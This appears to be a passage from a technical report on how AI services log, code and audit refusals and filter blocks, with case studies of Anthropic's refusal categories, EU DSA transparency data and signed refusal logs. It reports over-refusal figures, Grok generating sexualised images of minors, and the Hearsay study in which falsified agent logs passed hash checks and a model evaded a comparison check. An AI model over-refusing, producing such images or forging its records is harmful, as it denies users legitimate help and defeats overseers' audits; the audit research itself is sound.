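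A model may also give the wrong reason. *RefusalBench* (2025) tested models on questions they should decline because the information supplied was flawed. GPT-4o failed to decline in 4.3% of these cases but identified the right kind of flaw only 54.1% of the time. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. These were "cannot" cases, and models may do better or worse at explaining safety refusals. Either way, the log should mark each reason as "stated by the model" or "assigned by a reviewer", and only the second should count as a finding.

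A reviewer should leave refusals whose only reason is "cannot" out of the totals. For mixed cases like the gory picture, a simple rule is to count the refusal if the model would have declined even if it had the missing ability, and to record "cannot" as an additional reason.

### Cases with several reasons

When several reasons apply, the log should have one primary harm and list the others. Without a rule for choosing the primary one, two reviewers will choose differently and the company's totals will depend on who was working that day. These steps, taken in order, should settle nearly every case:

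1. Choose the harm that was enough on its own to cause the intervention. If only one harm passed its threshold, the choice ends here.
2. If several were enough, choose the most severe.
3. If there is still a tie, or no severity score, choose the narrower category. Use "other harm" only if no named value fits.
4. If that doesn't settle it, choose whichever comes first in the published list.

Suppose a filter rates the threat to publish an ex-partner's photos and address high for sex-related crimes and nonviolent crimes, and medium for privacy, and that any of these ratings would trigger a block. Step 2 removes privacy. Step 3 selects sex-related crimes, because "nonviolent crimes" covers offenses ranging from threats to arson. The log lists nonviolent crimes and privacy as additional harms.

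HaloGuard puts the highest-scoring category first. This is easy to automate, but the score measures confidence, so an obvious insult would outrank a possible bomb recipe, which the four steps put first.

Counting only the primary value also makes the category totals add up to the number of interventions. The 8,650 refusals in Von Recum and colleagues' study have about 1.3 labels each, so counting every label would give a total of roughly 11,200. But a count of primary harms alone can hide a harm that usually accompanies something worse, as privacy does in the example. For each harm, a company should publish both the number of interventions where it was primary and the number where it appeared at all.

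If a log entry stores two harms in one list and two rules in another, nobody can tell which rule goes with which harm. The log should store each harm with its own rule, detector and scores, and put the primary set first.

### How specific a reason has to be

Any use of a residual value should require text that explains what the content was and why no named value fits. Nobody can write this case by case for automated blocks, and the EU database shows how companies fill in a compulsory text box when the volume is high. Writing the explanation once for each type of content that a filter sends to "other harm", and linking to it from the log, is more practical. A null from Anthropic should be recorded as "unknown: provider gave no category" rather than "other", because the customer doesn't know what Anthropic judged the content to be.

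US credit law offers a precedent for requiring more than a vague label. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that turns down an application to give the specific, principal reasons. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the rule that it is not sufficient to attribute the decision to the lender's "internal standards or policies" or to a failure to reach a qualifying credit score. By that standard, "blocked: policy" would not count as a reason for blocking an AI output.

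The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, sets no fixed number of reasons in its official interpretation but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. That fits well with recording a primary reason and a short list of others.

Regulation B is a weaker model for how much detail to record. A lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, because it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The applicant can probably guess, but an auditor checking whether a filter worked properly needs the rule and the score.

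Lenders can also choose from a sample list of reasons, but a ready-made list tempts people to pick a reason that is only roughly right. In a circular, CFPB (2023) considered whether lenders that use AI may rely on the sample reasons even when those don't accurately identify the actual reason. A short list of codes creates the same temptation at AI services.

The duty to give specific reasons is still law, but the CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance on it. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that on 12 May 2025 the agency withdrew the 2023 circular, along with a 2022 circular on credit decisions made by complex algorithms. *Federal Agency Interpretation*, from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), notes that the agency withdrew 67 documents at once without questioning the content of any of them. Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026, but the three major changes listed in NCLC's *CFPB Guts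 Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* concern discrimination claims, discouraging people from applying, and special lending programmes, and none of them removes the duty to give reasons.

However, KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* reports that the US agency dropped denial reasons from the data that lenders must submit about small-business loans. A small business can still learn why a bank turned it down, but the regulator won't get the data to compare banks. So credit law is a sound precedent for the minimum a reason should contain, but not much help with building a log that outsiders can analyse.

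### The network administrator's record

The three rows for the administrator's request can now include reasons. The clause numbers, versions and scores are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Field | Row 1: stopped midway | Row 2: rerouted | Row 3: masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary harm | Hacking | See row 1 | Privacy |
| Additional harms | None | See row 1 | None |
| Ground | Published policy | See row 1 | Published policy |
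| Rule | Usage policy, clause 4.2, version of 1 September 2026 | See row 1 | Privacy policy, clause 3.1, version of 15 May 2026 |
| Detector | Security filter, version 7 | See row 1 | Personal-data filter, version 3 |
| Stage | Answer | See row 1 | Answer |
| Severity | Medium | See row 1 | Not provided |
| Confidence and threshold | 0.86; blocks at 0.80 | See row 1 | 0.99; masks at 0.50 |

Row 2 points to row 1 because the service rerouted the request only after the security filter had stopped Model A. Copying the reasons into row 2 would make one hacking case look like two.

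An auditor who searches for clause 4.2 will now find row 1 and see that the filter only just passed its threshold, so the case is a good one to review by hand. Row 3 is also worth reviewing, because the engineer's phone number may well have been on the manufacturer's website, and AILuminate's definition of a privacy hazard excludes public information. The company's own policy could be stricter, but the row gives the clause and its version, so the auditor can check the wording.

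## Testing and revising the codes

The first row of the administrator's record gives the harm as "hacking". If another reviewer read the same 120 words and chose "other harm", the company's hacking total would depend on which reviewer coded the event. A company can find out how often reviewers disagree by having two people code the same events without seeing each other's answers.

### Agreement between coders

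Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, code the same 100 blocked outputs using only two codes, A for self-harm and B for violence.

| | Ben: A | Ben: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Ana: B | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 70 of the 100 events, but two people who coded at random would also agree quite often. Ana uses A half the time and Ben uses it 60% of the time, so by chance they would both choose A in 0.50 × 0.60 = 30% of cases and both choose B in 0.50 × 0.40 = 20%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far two coders improve on chance:

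kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For Ana and Ben, this gives (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 100 events, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.58.

The table also shows that Ben chose self-harm for 20 events that Ana called violence, while Ana chose self-harm for only 10 that Ben called violence, so Ben reads "self-harm" more broadly. The definition may not cover a message in which someone threatens to hurt both themselves and a partner. Adding a sentence on how to code such messages would probably help more than telling the reviewers to be careful.

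Raw agreement misleads most when one answer dominates. Of Brandes's 25 statements from the EU database, 18 failed his lenient test for an explanation and 24 failed his strict one. If every statement that failed the lenient test also failed the strict one, the two tests agreed on 19 statements, or 76%. But chance alone would produce 70% agreement, so kappa is only 0.19. One reader applied both tests, so the low kappa reflects the difference between two definitions of "explanation" rather than disagreement between readers.

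Cohen's kappa suits two coders who have both coded every event. A company with eight reviewers who each see part of the log needs *Krippendorff's alpha*, which equals 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). It works with any number of coders, even if some haven't coded every event. It can also count some disagreements as worse than others, which matters for severity. In one common version, a disagreement between "low" and "medium" counts as 1, and one between "low" and "high" counts as 4. For Ana and Ben, alpha is also 0.40. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advises relying on codes only if alpha is at least 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.80.

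A company should calculate agreement for each code as well as for the whole list, because a good overall figure can hide one code that nobody applies consistently. High agreement also doesn't prove that the codes are right. Two reviewers who learned from the same bad example will agree, and a filter run twice on the same text will usually return the same code.

### What recent studies have measured

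There is little evidence on how well people agree about safety labels of this kind. The studies by von Recum and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Brandes can't provide a kappa for two independent labelers, because each label came from one person, a model, or a model checked by one person. People also tend to agree with a model's suggestion when they see it first.

Ranucci and colleagues had their human reader and their model work separately, and the two agreed poorly, especially on "other violation". If the 12% match rate for that category held for all 1,330 times the model used it, only about 160 of those labels would match a human reading.

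The largest recent test, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), compares totals from 630 million statements that eight social networks filed in the EU database in the second half of 2025 with those in the networks' own transparency reports for the same six months. Both sources in effect describe the same moderation work, so large differences between them need an explanation. All eight networks had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, and some gave contrasting figures in the two sources. This method can't identify which individual codes are wrong, but it needs no access to the content, so a regulator could run it every six months.

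### A wrong code or a wrong block

When a reviewer disagrees with a logged code, either the service correctly blocked the output but recorded the wrong reason, or it should not have blocked the output.

A review of 100 blocks coded "self-harm" might find that 60 were justified and correctly coded, 25 were justified but belonged under other codes, such as violence, and 15 were mistakes, such as blocking a nurse's question about overdose symptoms. The company can fix the 25 coding errors by defining the codes more clearly, but it has to change the filter or its threshold to prevent the 15 mistaken blocks.

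Reviewers should therefore answer two questions about each event, and the log should store the answers separately. They first decide whether the service should have acted under the policy in force that day. If it should have, they then choose the correct code. A mistaken block has no correct code, even if its subject matches the label. The nurse did ask about overdoses, so a reviewer who checked only the subject would mark the record as accurate.

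Anthropic measures mistaken blocks by code and sets prices accordingly. According to its *Claude Platform release notes*, Anthropic stopped charging in early June 2026 for refusals that arrive before any output, then resumed charging on 24 September for the three categories with "low volumes of false positives". It gives no figures, and a code with few false positives can still have a high error rate. For example, if a rare code has 1,000 blocks and a 50% error rate, it produces 500 errors, while a common code with 100,000 blocks and a 5% error rate produces 5,000. Someone blocked under the rare code is still ten times as likely to have been blocked by mistake.

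### Correcting a published count

Miscoding distorts totals as well as individual records. *Precision* is the share of events with a given code that really belong there. *Recall* is the share of all the events that belong under the code that actually received it. An analyst who knows both can correct the count:

true cases = coded events × precision / recall

If a service codes 100 events as "self-harm" with a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.75, the true number of justified self-harm blocks is 100 × 0.60 / 0.75 = 80. Sixty of these are among the 100 coded events, and the service filed the other 20 under other codes. A company that published the raw figure of 100 would overstate its self-harm cases by 25%.

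The formula also shows how the published figure can change when the number of true cases does not. If there are again 80 true cases the next quarter, but a better filter raises both precision and recall to 0.90, the service codes 80 events as self-harm and the published figure drops from 100 to 80. A newspaper could report a 20% fall in self-harm cases when only the labelling had improved.

The total for a code is correct whenever its precision and recall are equal, even if both are low. If both are 0.50, half the records under the code are wrong, but the count is still right because an equal number of records that should have the code are missing it. That might be enough for a regulator who only wants totals, but an investigator who opened a record under that code would have an even chance of reading a false reason.

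### Which events to review

Few companies can review every intervention, so most have to estimate precision and recall from samples. Say a service logs 100,000 interventions in a quarter, of which 10,000 have the code "self-harm" and 40 have the code "indiscriminate weapons". A random sample of 1,000 would include about 100 self-harm events and would have about a two-in-three chance of including no weapons events. Sampling by code is better, for example by reviewing 100 events from each code, or all of them if the code has fewer than 100.

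The results then need weighting, because each reviewed self-harm event represents 100 events in the log, while each weapons event represents only itself. Without weights, the 40 weapons events would have far too much influence on the overall accuracy.

Suppose the reviewers find that 60 of the 100 self-harm events are correctly coded. That implies about 6,000 correct events out of 10,000. To estimate recall, they also read 400 random events from the 90,000 with other codes and find nine self-harm cases. That implies about 2,025 misfiled cases, which makes recall 6,000 / 8,025, or 0.75.

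That estimate is much less certain than it looks because it rests on nine events. Finding nine in the sample is consistent with a true total of about 900 to 3,800 misfiled cases, so the true recall could be between about 0.61 and 0.87. Recall is usually the harder of the two to measure. A company that publishes a corrected count should give its range.

So far the sample covers only events in the log. Harmful answers that no filter caught have no code, and neither do most refusals that the model writes itself. Random sampling works badly for the missed answers because they are rare. If the service should have blocked one answer in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 delivered answers will contain none about 90% of the time. Finding none in 1,000 is still compatible with a rate of about 0.3%, or 30,000 missed cases for a service that delivers ten million answers. Reviewers will find more by concentrating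 on answers that scored just below a filter's threshold, with a small random sample of the rest as a check. They can also send the service test requests for which they know the correct code. Model-written refusals are common enough for an ordinary random sample, if the service has a way to find them.

Reviewers shouldn't see the logged code until they have chosen their own. Otherwise many will accept a plausible label, and the measured precision will be too high.

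### When to revise the list

Low agreement on a code is one reason to revise the list, and a large or growing residual category is another. No standard threshold exists, but a simple test is to sort a sample of residual cases by subject. If one kind of case turns up more often than the smallest named code, it probably deserves its own code. Google Shopping's formatting rule for product photos would easily have qualified for one.

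The residual share can fall without the coding getting better. If managers tell reviewers to avoid "other", reviewers will file odd cases under the closest named code, which lowers both the residual share and the precision of the named codes. A company should therefore look at both measures together.

Customers of an AI provider can run only part of this test. A business that uses Claude can calculate what share of its refusals have a null category or the code "general_harms". But it can't find out what triggered Anthropic's filter in those cases, so it can't tell which new code would help.

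### How to change codes safely

Every revision puts some comparison over time at risk. A few rules limit the damage.

Each code needs an identifier that never changes, separate from the label people read. The company can correct a label's spelling or shorten it without changing the identifier, but if it changes which events belong under the code, it should create a new identifier. It should keep retired codes in the published list with their end dates and never reuse their identifiers. If "H07" meant defamation until March and election fraud from April, a search for H07 would return both, with nothing to indicate the change.

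Each record should have a version stamp for the code list as well as the policy and the detector. A date is a poor substitute, because a service may introduce a new list gradually or file records late.

A crosswalk then connects the old list to the new one. It should state whether the company renamed, merged, split, retired or added each code, because these changes affect comparisons over time differently. An analyst can add up the old counts for merged codes to get a consistent trend line, but can't divide the old counts for a split code because the old records lack the necessary information.

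Coding the same events with both the old and new lists for a while solves part of that problem. If a company splits "nonviolent crimes" into "hacking", "fraud" and "other nonviolent crimes", its reviewers could apply both lists to 500 events that fall under the old code. If they find 150 hacking cases, 300 frauds and 50 others, the company can estimate that an earlier quarter with 2,000 nonviolent crimes had about 600 hacking cases, 1,200 frauds and 200 others. It can't use these proportions to recode individual records, and the estimates become less reliable for earlier periods, when the mix of crimes may have been different.

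The same method works when the filter changes but the list does not. The company runs the old and new filters on the same requests for a few weeks, acts on the results of only one filter, and publishes both counts for that period. Readers can then see how much of a jump in the counts comes from the change of filter.

### Anthropic's list, May to November 2026

Anthropic's refusal categories went through several kinds of change in six months.

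| Date in 2026 | Change | Likely effect on a trend line |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Anthropic first documents the field, with "cyber", "bio" and null | Many customers' lines start here, although refusals happened earlier |
| 9 June | Adds "reasoning_extraction", making three named categories | Starts from zero |
| By 16 June | Adds "frontier_llm", making four | Starts from zero, although Anthropic was already intervening |
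| 7 August | Announces new rules for the biology filter; no change to the list | "bio" falls steeply |
| 24 September | Resumes charging for three categories | Those three may fall if people stop retrying |
| By 24 November | Adds "general_harms", making five | Null may fall, or the total may rise |

The hidden safeguard behind the "frontier_llm" category had been in place since Fable 5 launched on 9 June, but customers could not count its interventions until Anthropic added the category, which its guide listed by 16 June. A chart of refusals would therefore show the "frontier_llm" line starting in mid-June, and readers could easily mistake that for the start of a new problem.

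Refusals coded "general_harms" may previously have had a null category, which Anthropic's June guide gave as the value for refusals outside the named categories, or Anthropic may have added filters for new subjects. A customer can check this in its own log. If it had 1,000 nulls a month before the change, and 300 nulls and 700 "general_harms" afterwards, Anthropic probably relabelled existing refusals. If it still had 1,000 nulls alongside the 700, Anthropic probably added filters.

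The customer needs the date of the change to run that check, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have published one. The Anthropic release notes up to 9 November don't record the addition of "frontier_llm" or "general_harms", although they announced "reasoning_extraction" on the day it was added. Dated copies of the guide show that "frontier_llm" was added within a window of about a week, but they place "general_harms" only somewhere between mid-June and late November. A version number in every response would have shown customers when the list of codes changed.

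It is also uncertain what the null line counts. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) wrote in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide Anthropic published on launch day, that refusals by the model itself also arrive with the stop reason "refusal". But other Anthropic documentation treats them as ordinary text. If the guide was right at the time, some nulls from June may be refusals written by the model, and later nulls may not be comparable.

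The largest break in the counts occurred under a code whose name stayed the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. A customer with 1,000 "bio" refusals a week might see about 150 after the update, even if the same users asked the same questions. Someone who didn't know about the update could conclude that dangerous requests had fallen sharply, or that Anthropic had stopped checking for them.

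Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology questions and accepted many false positives. Over several weeks it rewrote the rules that tell the filter which content to allow. So the code "bio" first meant something close to "this is about biology" and later came closer to "this could be dangerous". The documentation doesn't reflect that history well. On 9 June Bricken and colleagues described the code as covering biology and life-sciences content. By 16 June Anthropic's guide defined it as a request that "could enable biological harm", almost two months before the filter changed to match.

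Anthropic should arguably have renamed the code in August under the rule about identifiers, but that would have broken every customer's software for a change that most of them welcomed. A version stamp for the filter is better because it shows that the filter changed without affecting the programs that read the code. The 85% figure can serve as a rough conversion factor, but it pools all of Anthropic's products, and a hospital's requests may have changed far more or less than a games company's.

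Several other changes affected the counts but not the list. Anthropic inserts a marker when one model takes over from another. In June the marker named only the two models, but by November it also gave the category of the refusal, according to Anthropic. A customer who counted "bio" cases from these markers would have found none in June. Anthropic's guide also covered one model in June and six in November, so a customer that moved to newer models may have encountered filters it didn't have before. Access to Fable 5 was interrupted until Anthropic restored it on 1 July, which leaves a gap in that model's counts. Comparing refusals per 1,000 requests, one model at a time, removes some of these effects.

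Adding codes to the list can also break software. Bricken and colleagues told developers that a category, when present, is one of three values. A program that accepted only those three would have rejected "frontier_llm" records within about a week. A log should store an unfamiliar code as it arrives and flag it for human review.

### The EU schema change of 1 July 2025

The European Commission changed its whole database schema on the day new rules for platforms' transparency reports took effect, so that the database would match the new reports. The Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025) explains that inconsistent reporting had made companies hard to compare. The number of categories rose from 14 to 16, but that net increase doesn't reflect most of the changes.

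| Before 1 July 2025 | From 1 July 2025 | Likely effect on a trend line |
|---|---|---|
| Ten categories, including self-harm, violence, and scams and fraud | Same names | Continues, though new categories may take some cases |
| Scope of platform service | Other violation of provider's terms and conditions | Rises, because the new name covers more |
| Unsafe and/or illegal products | Unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products | May rise, since a platform can prohibit legal goods |
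| Pornography or sexualised content | No category | Falls to zero |
| Non-consensual behaviour | No category | Falls to zero |
| No category | Cyber violence; cyber violence against women; consumer information infringements; type not specified by the notifier | Start from zero |

Removing the pornography category shows how much a revision can change another category's share. The pornography category held 8.77% of the social-media statements that Drolsbach and Pröllochs studied in 2023, and the residual category held 49.06%. If platforms moved all the pornography statements to the residual category and nothing else changed, the residual share would rise to 57.83%. By the test described earlier, that increase would look like a reason to revise the list, even though a revision had caused it.

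An analyst can repair this break in some cases. The keyword "adult sexual material" exists in both versions of the schema, so it links the old category to the new one. But this works only for platforms that fill in keywords, and several of the largest didn't in the early data.

"Non-consensual behaviour" is harder to track over time. Most of its cases presumably now belong under one of the two cyber-violence categories, depending on who the victim was. Old statements rarely contain that information, so nobody can recode them reliably. The line for cyber violence against women therefore has to start in July 2025.

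The European Commission publishes a crosswalk that lists old and new values side by side, which is more than Anthropic offers. Older statements also keep their original codes. However, the crosswalk's keyword mappings are incomplete. The old schema had separate keywords for disinformation, misinformation and foreign information manipulation, and the new one has a single keyword that names all three. The crosswalk maps only "disinformation" to the new keyword and lists the other two without a successor. Anyone who followed it literally would see misinformation disappear from the data on 1 July and disinformation jump.

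The Commission also kept some identifiers while changing their descriptions. The description for the hate speech keyword used to be "Hate speech", and is now "Illegal incitement to violence and hatred based on protected characteristics (hate speech)". The new wording is narrower, since a platform may ban many hateful posts that are legal. A chart of this keyword would show no break at July 2025, yet a fall could come from the new definition alone. This is worse for an analyst than a category that suddenly drops to zero, because people are more likely to investigate the drop.

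The published list of fields doesn't include the schema version, so a reader has to infer it from the submission date. Because platforms file late, that date is a poor guide to when they made a decision. Trujillo and colleagues found a median delay of 30.9 days at X and 17.6 days at TikTok in the second half of 2025. Statements filed in July under the new codes could therefore describe decisions that moderators made in June with the old codes in mind.

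X also filed almost nothing in the first 56 days after the change. In a chart based on filing dates, its line for every category therefore drops to nearly zero on 1 July and recovers later, which looks like an effect of the new schema. A chart based on decision dates would fill in much of this gap. The Commission's changelog mentions no period in which platforms used both schemas, so there are no statements with both sets of codes that could be used to distinguish a change of definition from a change in moderation.

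Comparing statements over long periods also takes more work than searching the database. Under the European Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024), statements leave the search index after 180 days and remain only in daily download files. Anyone comparing 2024 with 2026 has to process those files and apply the crosswalk to them.

The European Commission now says that people can easily compare platforms' decisions in areas such as cyber violence, and that matching categories let them check the database against the reports. Checks by Trujillo and colleagues only partly support this claim. Shared categories made an automated comparison possible for the first time, but remaining differences between the two systems prevented a full match, and many problems from the database's early years persisted.

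## Showing that the log is complete and true

Reviewers who test the codes in a log draw their sample from that log, so the sample can't include events the service never recorded. A false row, or one that someone filled in a month later, may look the same as any other.

The case of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows why outsiders want more than the company's word. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) recounts that in late 2025 and early 2026 people on the social network X could ask Grok to alter photos of real people, and that Grok undressed children. *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported on 7 January that Grok was still producing sexualised images of well-known women and of minors. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (Center for Countering Digital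 Hate, 2026) estimates from a sample that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Two attorneys general have since sued several of Musk's companies, according to *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (Scripps News, 2026).

xAI announced technical restrictions in January. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June the magazine Wired still found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's website. That doesn't settle whether the restrictions worked, because Grok may have made those images before January. Outsiders could see the images, but they had no way to see how many requests Grok had refused before and after the change.

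### One outcome for every attempt

Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, cites the Grok case as the reason for a common record of refusals. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. SCITT is an existing IETF design for public logs of signed statements. The proposed method has four steps:

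1. When a request arrives, the service writes an ATTEMPT record before any safety check begins. The record holds an ID, the time, the name of the system, the type of input and a *hash* of the prompt. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, and nobody can calculate the text back from it.
2. When the service has dealt with the request, it writes one outcome record that refers to the attempt's ID. The outcome is DENY, GENERATE or ERROR.
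3. The service signs both records and sends them to a *transparency service*, which keeps a log that it can add to but not edit. The transparency service returns a receipt as proof that it holds the record.
4. An auditor checks that every attempt has exactly one outcome. The transparency service doesn't do this check itself.

If the rule holds, the totals have to satisfy a simple equation:

attempts = generated + denied + errors

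Suppose a service registers 10,000 attempts in a day and records 9,400 as generated, 450 as denied and 90 as errors. That leaves 60 attempts with no recorded outcome. Some may be waiting for a human reviewer, a crash may have erased the outcomes of others, and the company may have chosen not to record what happened. The 60 are only 0.6% of the attempts, but if all of them were denials, the true number of denials would be 510, 13% more than the company reported.

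The auditor has to match IDs as well as add up totals. If 60 attempts have no outcome and 60 others have two, the totals still match, but the log is wrong for 120 attempts.

### What a balanced count can hide

The company in this example could delete the 60 unexplained attempts, which would leave 9,940 on both sides. In the August version of the draft, Kamimura wrote that logging attempts early "prevents" a service from recording only the safe requests. Kamimura dropped that word from the current version, dated 24 October, and now writes only that an attempt without an outcome is visible once the service has registered it. Kamimura also warns that deleting an attempt together with its outcome keeps the count balanced. The transparency service's copy would expose the deletion, but only if the company had already sent the records. For the simplest deployments, Kamimura suggests sending them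 once a day, which gives a company hours to delete records before they are sent.

The draft states that the method can't detect a request the service never logged. Kamimura suggests secure hardware that confirms which software is running on it, but adds that even this wouldn't prove that the service logged every request.

The totals still balance when outcomes are recorded wrongly. A company that wanted to report fewer denials could record some as errors. Outcomes can also be mislabeled unintentionally. The service would probably log a refusal written by the model as GENERATE, so an unknown share of the 9,400 generated answers could be refusals.

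The standard makes the reason for a denial optional, so the log would meet it even if all 450 denials lacked a risk category. The draft's sample list has 11 categories. Most, such as sexual images of children and imitation of an artist's style, are suited to image generators. None covers hacking or fraud, so the block in the network administrator's case would fall under "other".

The draft also has no outcome for an edited or rerouted answer. In that case, the security filter stopped Model A, which is a DENY, and then Model B answered, which is a GENERATE. Two outcomes for one attempt count as a data integrity failure. The service could log Model B's answer as a second attempt, but then one question from one user would become two attempts. Or it could log only the GENERATE, but then there would be no record that the filter stopped Model A.

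The log described in earlier sections avoids this problem because it keeps one outcome for the whole request and a separate row for each intervention. The completeness check can then run on requests. It needs one more outcome value, "technical failure", so that a server fault doesn't look like a block:

requests = full answers + partial answers + alternatives or advice only + nothing + technical failures

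The draft allows services to add their own fields, so a company could include action codes and request IDs in its records. But treating the draft as a standard would be a mistake. The IETF's site lists it as one person's submission, with no publication stream, and it expires on 27 April 2027. Kamimura, who works under the name of the VeritasChain Standards Organization, knows of no outside implementation and of no regulator, court or auditor that has accepted these records as evidence. The SCITT design that the draft builds on is further along, and the IETF published it in June 2026.

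Such a log would have helped somewhat in the Grok case. Investigators could have compared the share of DENY outcomes before and after January to see whether the restrictions changed anything. If the service had also stored a hash of each image, which the draft makes optional, an investigator could have hashed a deepfake found in June and looked up the day Grok made it, provided nobody had resized the file. The log would not have shown that an image was harmful, because GENERATE means only that the system produced something.

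### Signed logs can still be false

Companies often describe their logs as tamper-proof, usually meaning that the log has signatures and a *hash chain*, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters an entry, the hashes after it no longer match. This works only if somebody outside the company holds a copy of a recent hash. Otherwise the company can alter an entry and recalculate the rest of the chain.

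A hash chain protects whatever the company wrote, including anything false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on coding agents, where the program that runs the agent usually also writes the only record of the run. They added a hash chain to one such program, then made it leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in 14 others. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check. The researchers also used language models to inspect the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

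They also found a real gap in the logs of SWE-agent, a widely used research tool that accepts one command from the model at a time. When the model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Faults of this kind affected 19 of 28 runs with one model. The rejections were due to formatting, not safety, but an unlogged safety intervention would also leave a record with nothing obviously missing.

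Careful reading often misses altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and tested three language models. The model that was best at telling altered records from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. A majority of three human readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

A second record, made outside the agent program, worked much better. Dai and colleagues logged all traffic between the program and the model, every process the program started and every file it changed. They then compared this log with the program's own record. Anything missing from the program's record was an omission, and anything found only there was an invention or a change. Using rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 clean records.

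The researchers had to tune the rules to get that result. On an earlier set, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean records until they added more exceptions. When they gave a language model the rules and asked it to evade them, it got 35 forgeries past the check by repeating genuine sentences, though a stricter version stopped this. All the tasks were coding jobs of at most seven minutes, so the error rates for a chat service with millions of users could be quite different. The method also needs extra storage, because the outside log has to be at least as large as the records it checks.

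A business that buys access to a model may already have a second record of its calls, kept by the model provider. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 calls, and every one matched their outside log exactly. A business could compare its intervention log with its provider's copy in the same way, unless the two have agreed that the provider keeps no data. A company that runs its own model has no outside provider and would have to arrange for someone else to keep a second record.

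### Claims that records can settle

A company's own log cannot establish that its service stopped every answer its policy forbids, however well the company protects the log, so a second writer is needed. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose that in one version of November, the service stopped every forbidden answer. In another version, it stopped the same answers but let one more forbidden answer through and left it out of the log. The two logs are identical, including their signatures, so any method that reads only the log must give the same verdict for both months. A verdict that the claim is true would be wrong for the second.

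Disproving a claim is easier than proving it, since one genuine exception is enough. Zhao therefore uses three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. An auditor who finds a claim undecidable should name the missing record, so the company knows what to keep next time.

Before an auditor can reach any verdict, the claim has to specify four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. Take the company in the administrator's case, which might tell the public, "We send flagged security questions to a weaker model." In checkable form, the claim could be:

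- **Policy:** usage policy, clause 4.2, version of 1 September 2026. After a stop under this clause, only Model B may answer.
- **Actions and period:** every stop by the security filter from 1 to 30 November 2026.
- **Records:** the filter's log, written by the safety team, and the usage records of both models, written by the billing team.
- **Decision rule:** one stopped request that Model A went on to answer contradicts the claim. To support it, the usage records must cover every request in the month, and each stop must have an answer from Model B or none at all.

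If the billing team lost its records for 9 November, the claim can't be settled unless records from another day show that it is false. Losing the records is itself a failing, but it doesn't prove that the company broke its policy.

Zhao's proof assumes that the second writer is accurate and outside the control of the people under audit. A billing team in the same company meets that condition only partly. It has its own reason to count correctly, since customers complain about wrong bills, but an outside auditor might still want a sample from customers' own logs. Zhao applies the method to an invented case about an agent that sends emails, and hasn't tested it on a real one.

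### Specific, true and right

Brandes separates a record's form from its adequacy, as described in the first section. His full scheme has four properties, and the first row of the administrator's record shows how they differ.

| Property | What it means for the stop of Model A | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the schema ("conformance") | Every required field has an allowed value | Software |
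| Specific enough to use ("adequacy") | The row names clause 4.2 and not just "policy" | A reader |
| True ("fidelity") | The security filter did stop Model A, with a score of 0.86 | A record by another writer |
| Documents a right decision ("merits") | Clause 4.2 does forbid those 120 words | Someone who applies the clause to the text |

Passing a schema check is little evidence that a record has the other three properties. Of the 164 defects that Brandes planted in his synthetic records, the schema check caught 51, all of them deletions of required fields. It missed 60 emptied answers, 23 missing fields that only some types of decision need, and 30 contradictions, such as a rule that relied on evidence the record didn't list. Brandes notes that the 31% detection rate depends on how many defects of each kind he planted, so it doesn't predict how a schema check would perform on real records.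 He also blanked everything the schema allowed, and the record still passed with all 19 of the fields that should have explained the decision empty.

Stricter automatic checks caught all the planted defects, but one record still passed every check after Brandes rewrote it to show a reviewer's dissenting vote as agreement. Only a comparison with the voting software's own log would have exposed the change. Another record, in which he truthfully described a wrong decision, also passed, but a reader could find the mistake because the record contained both the rule and the dates that showed the rule didn't apply. Since a company can't promise that its filters are always right, its intervention log should contain enough information for somebody else to show when they were wrong.

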